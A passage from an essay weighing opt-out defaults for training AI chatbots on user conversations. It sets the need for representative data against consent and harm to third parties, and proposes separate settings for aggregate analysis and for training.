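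Defenders of opt-out defaults can argue that they produce more representative data. If the switch started off, most people would probably leave it off, for the same reason that most now leave it on. The developer would then learn from a small, unrepresentative group, as it already does with feedback buttons, and would probably see few conversations from beginners. Defenders can also point out that people who refuse training still benefit from it, for example when Anthropic reduces sycophancy in relationship advice. Anthropic also argues that the data helps it detect scams and abuse more accurately and flag fewer harmless conversations.

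The argument against this default is that a company can infer very little about what users want from their silence, especially when the consequences are hard to see and can't be undone. A user who discovers the setting after two years can protect only future conversations. This matters more as the service becomes more personal, and people already use chatbots as therapists and friends. The default also affects people who never had a choice. The girlfriend in the example has no account, but six complaints about her could enter a training set because her boyfriend didn't change his setting.

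The need for representative data is a much stronger argument for analysing conversations than for training on them. A developer needs a broad sample to find and count failures, but it can often fix them with invented scenarios. This favours separate settings. Aggregate analysis with good privacy protection could stay on by default, while human reading and training on a user's own text would require the user to opt in.

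Separate settings would add confusion, as the Codex setting already does. A company that trains directly on reactions, like Cursor, would also lose much of its training signal if few people agreed. It could reduce the loss by asking when the request makes sense, such as right after someone clicks thumbs-down and has a reason to want the problem fixed. The prompt could let them choose whether to send only the bad reply, the last few messages or the whole conversation. At present, OpenAI and Anthropic both take the whole conversation.
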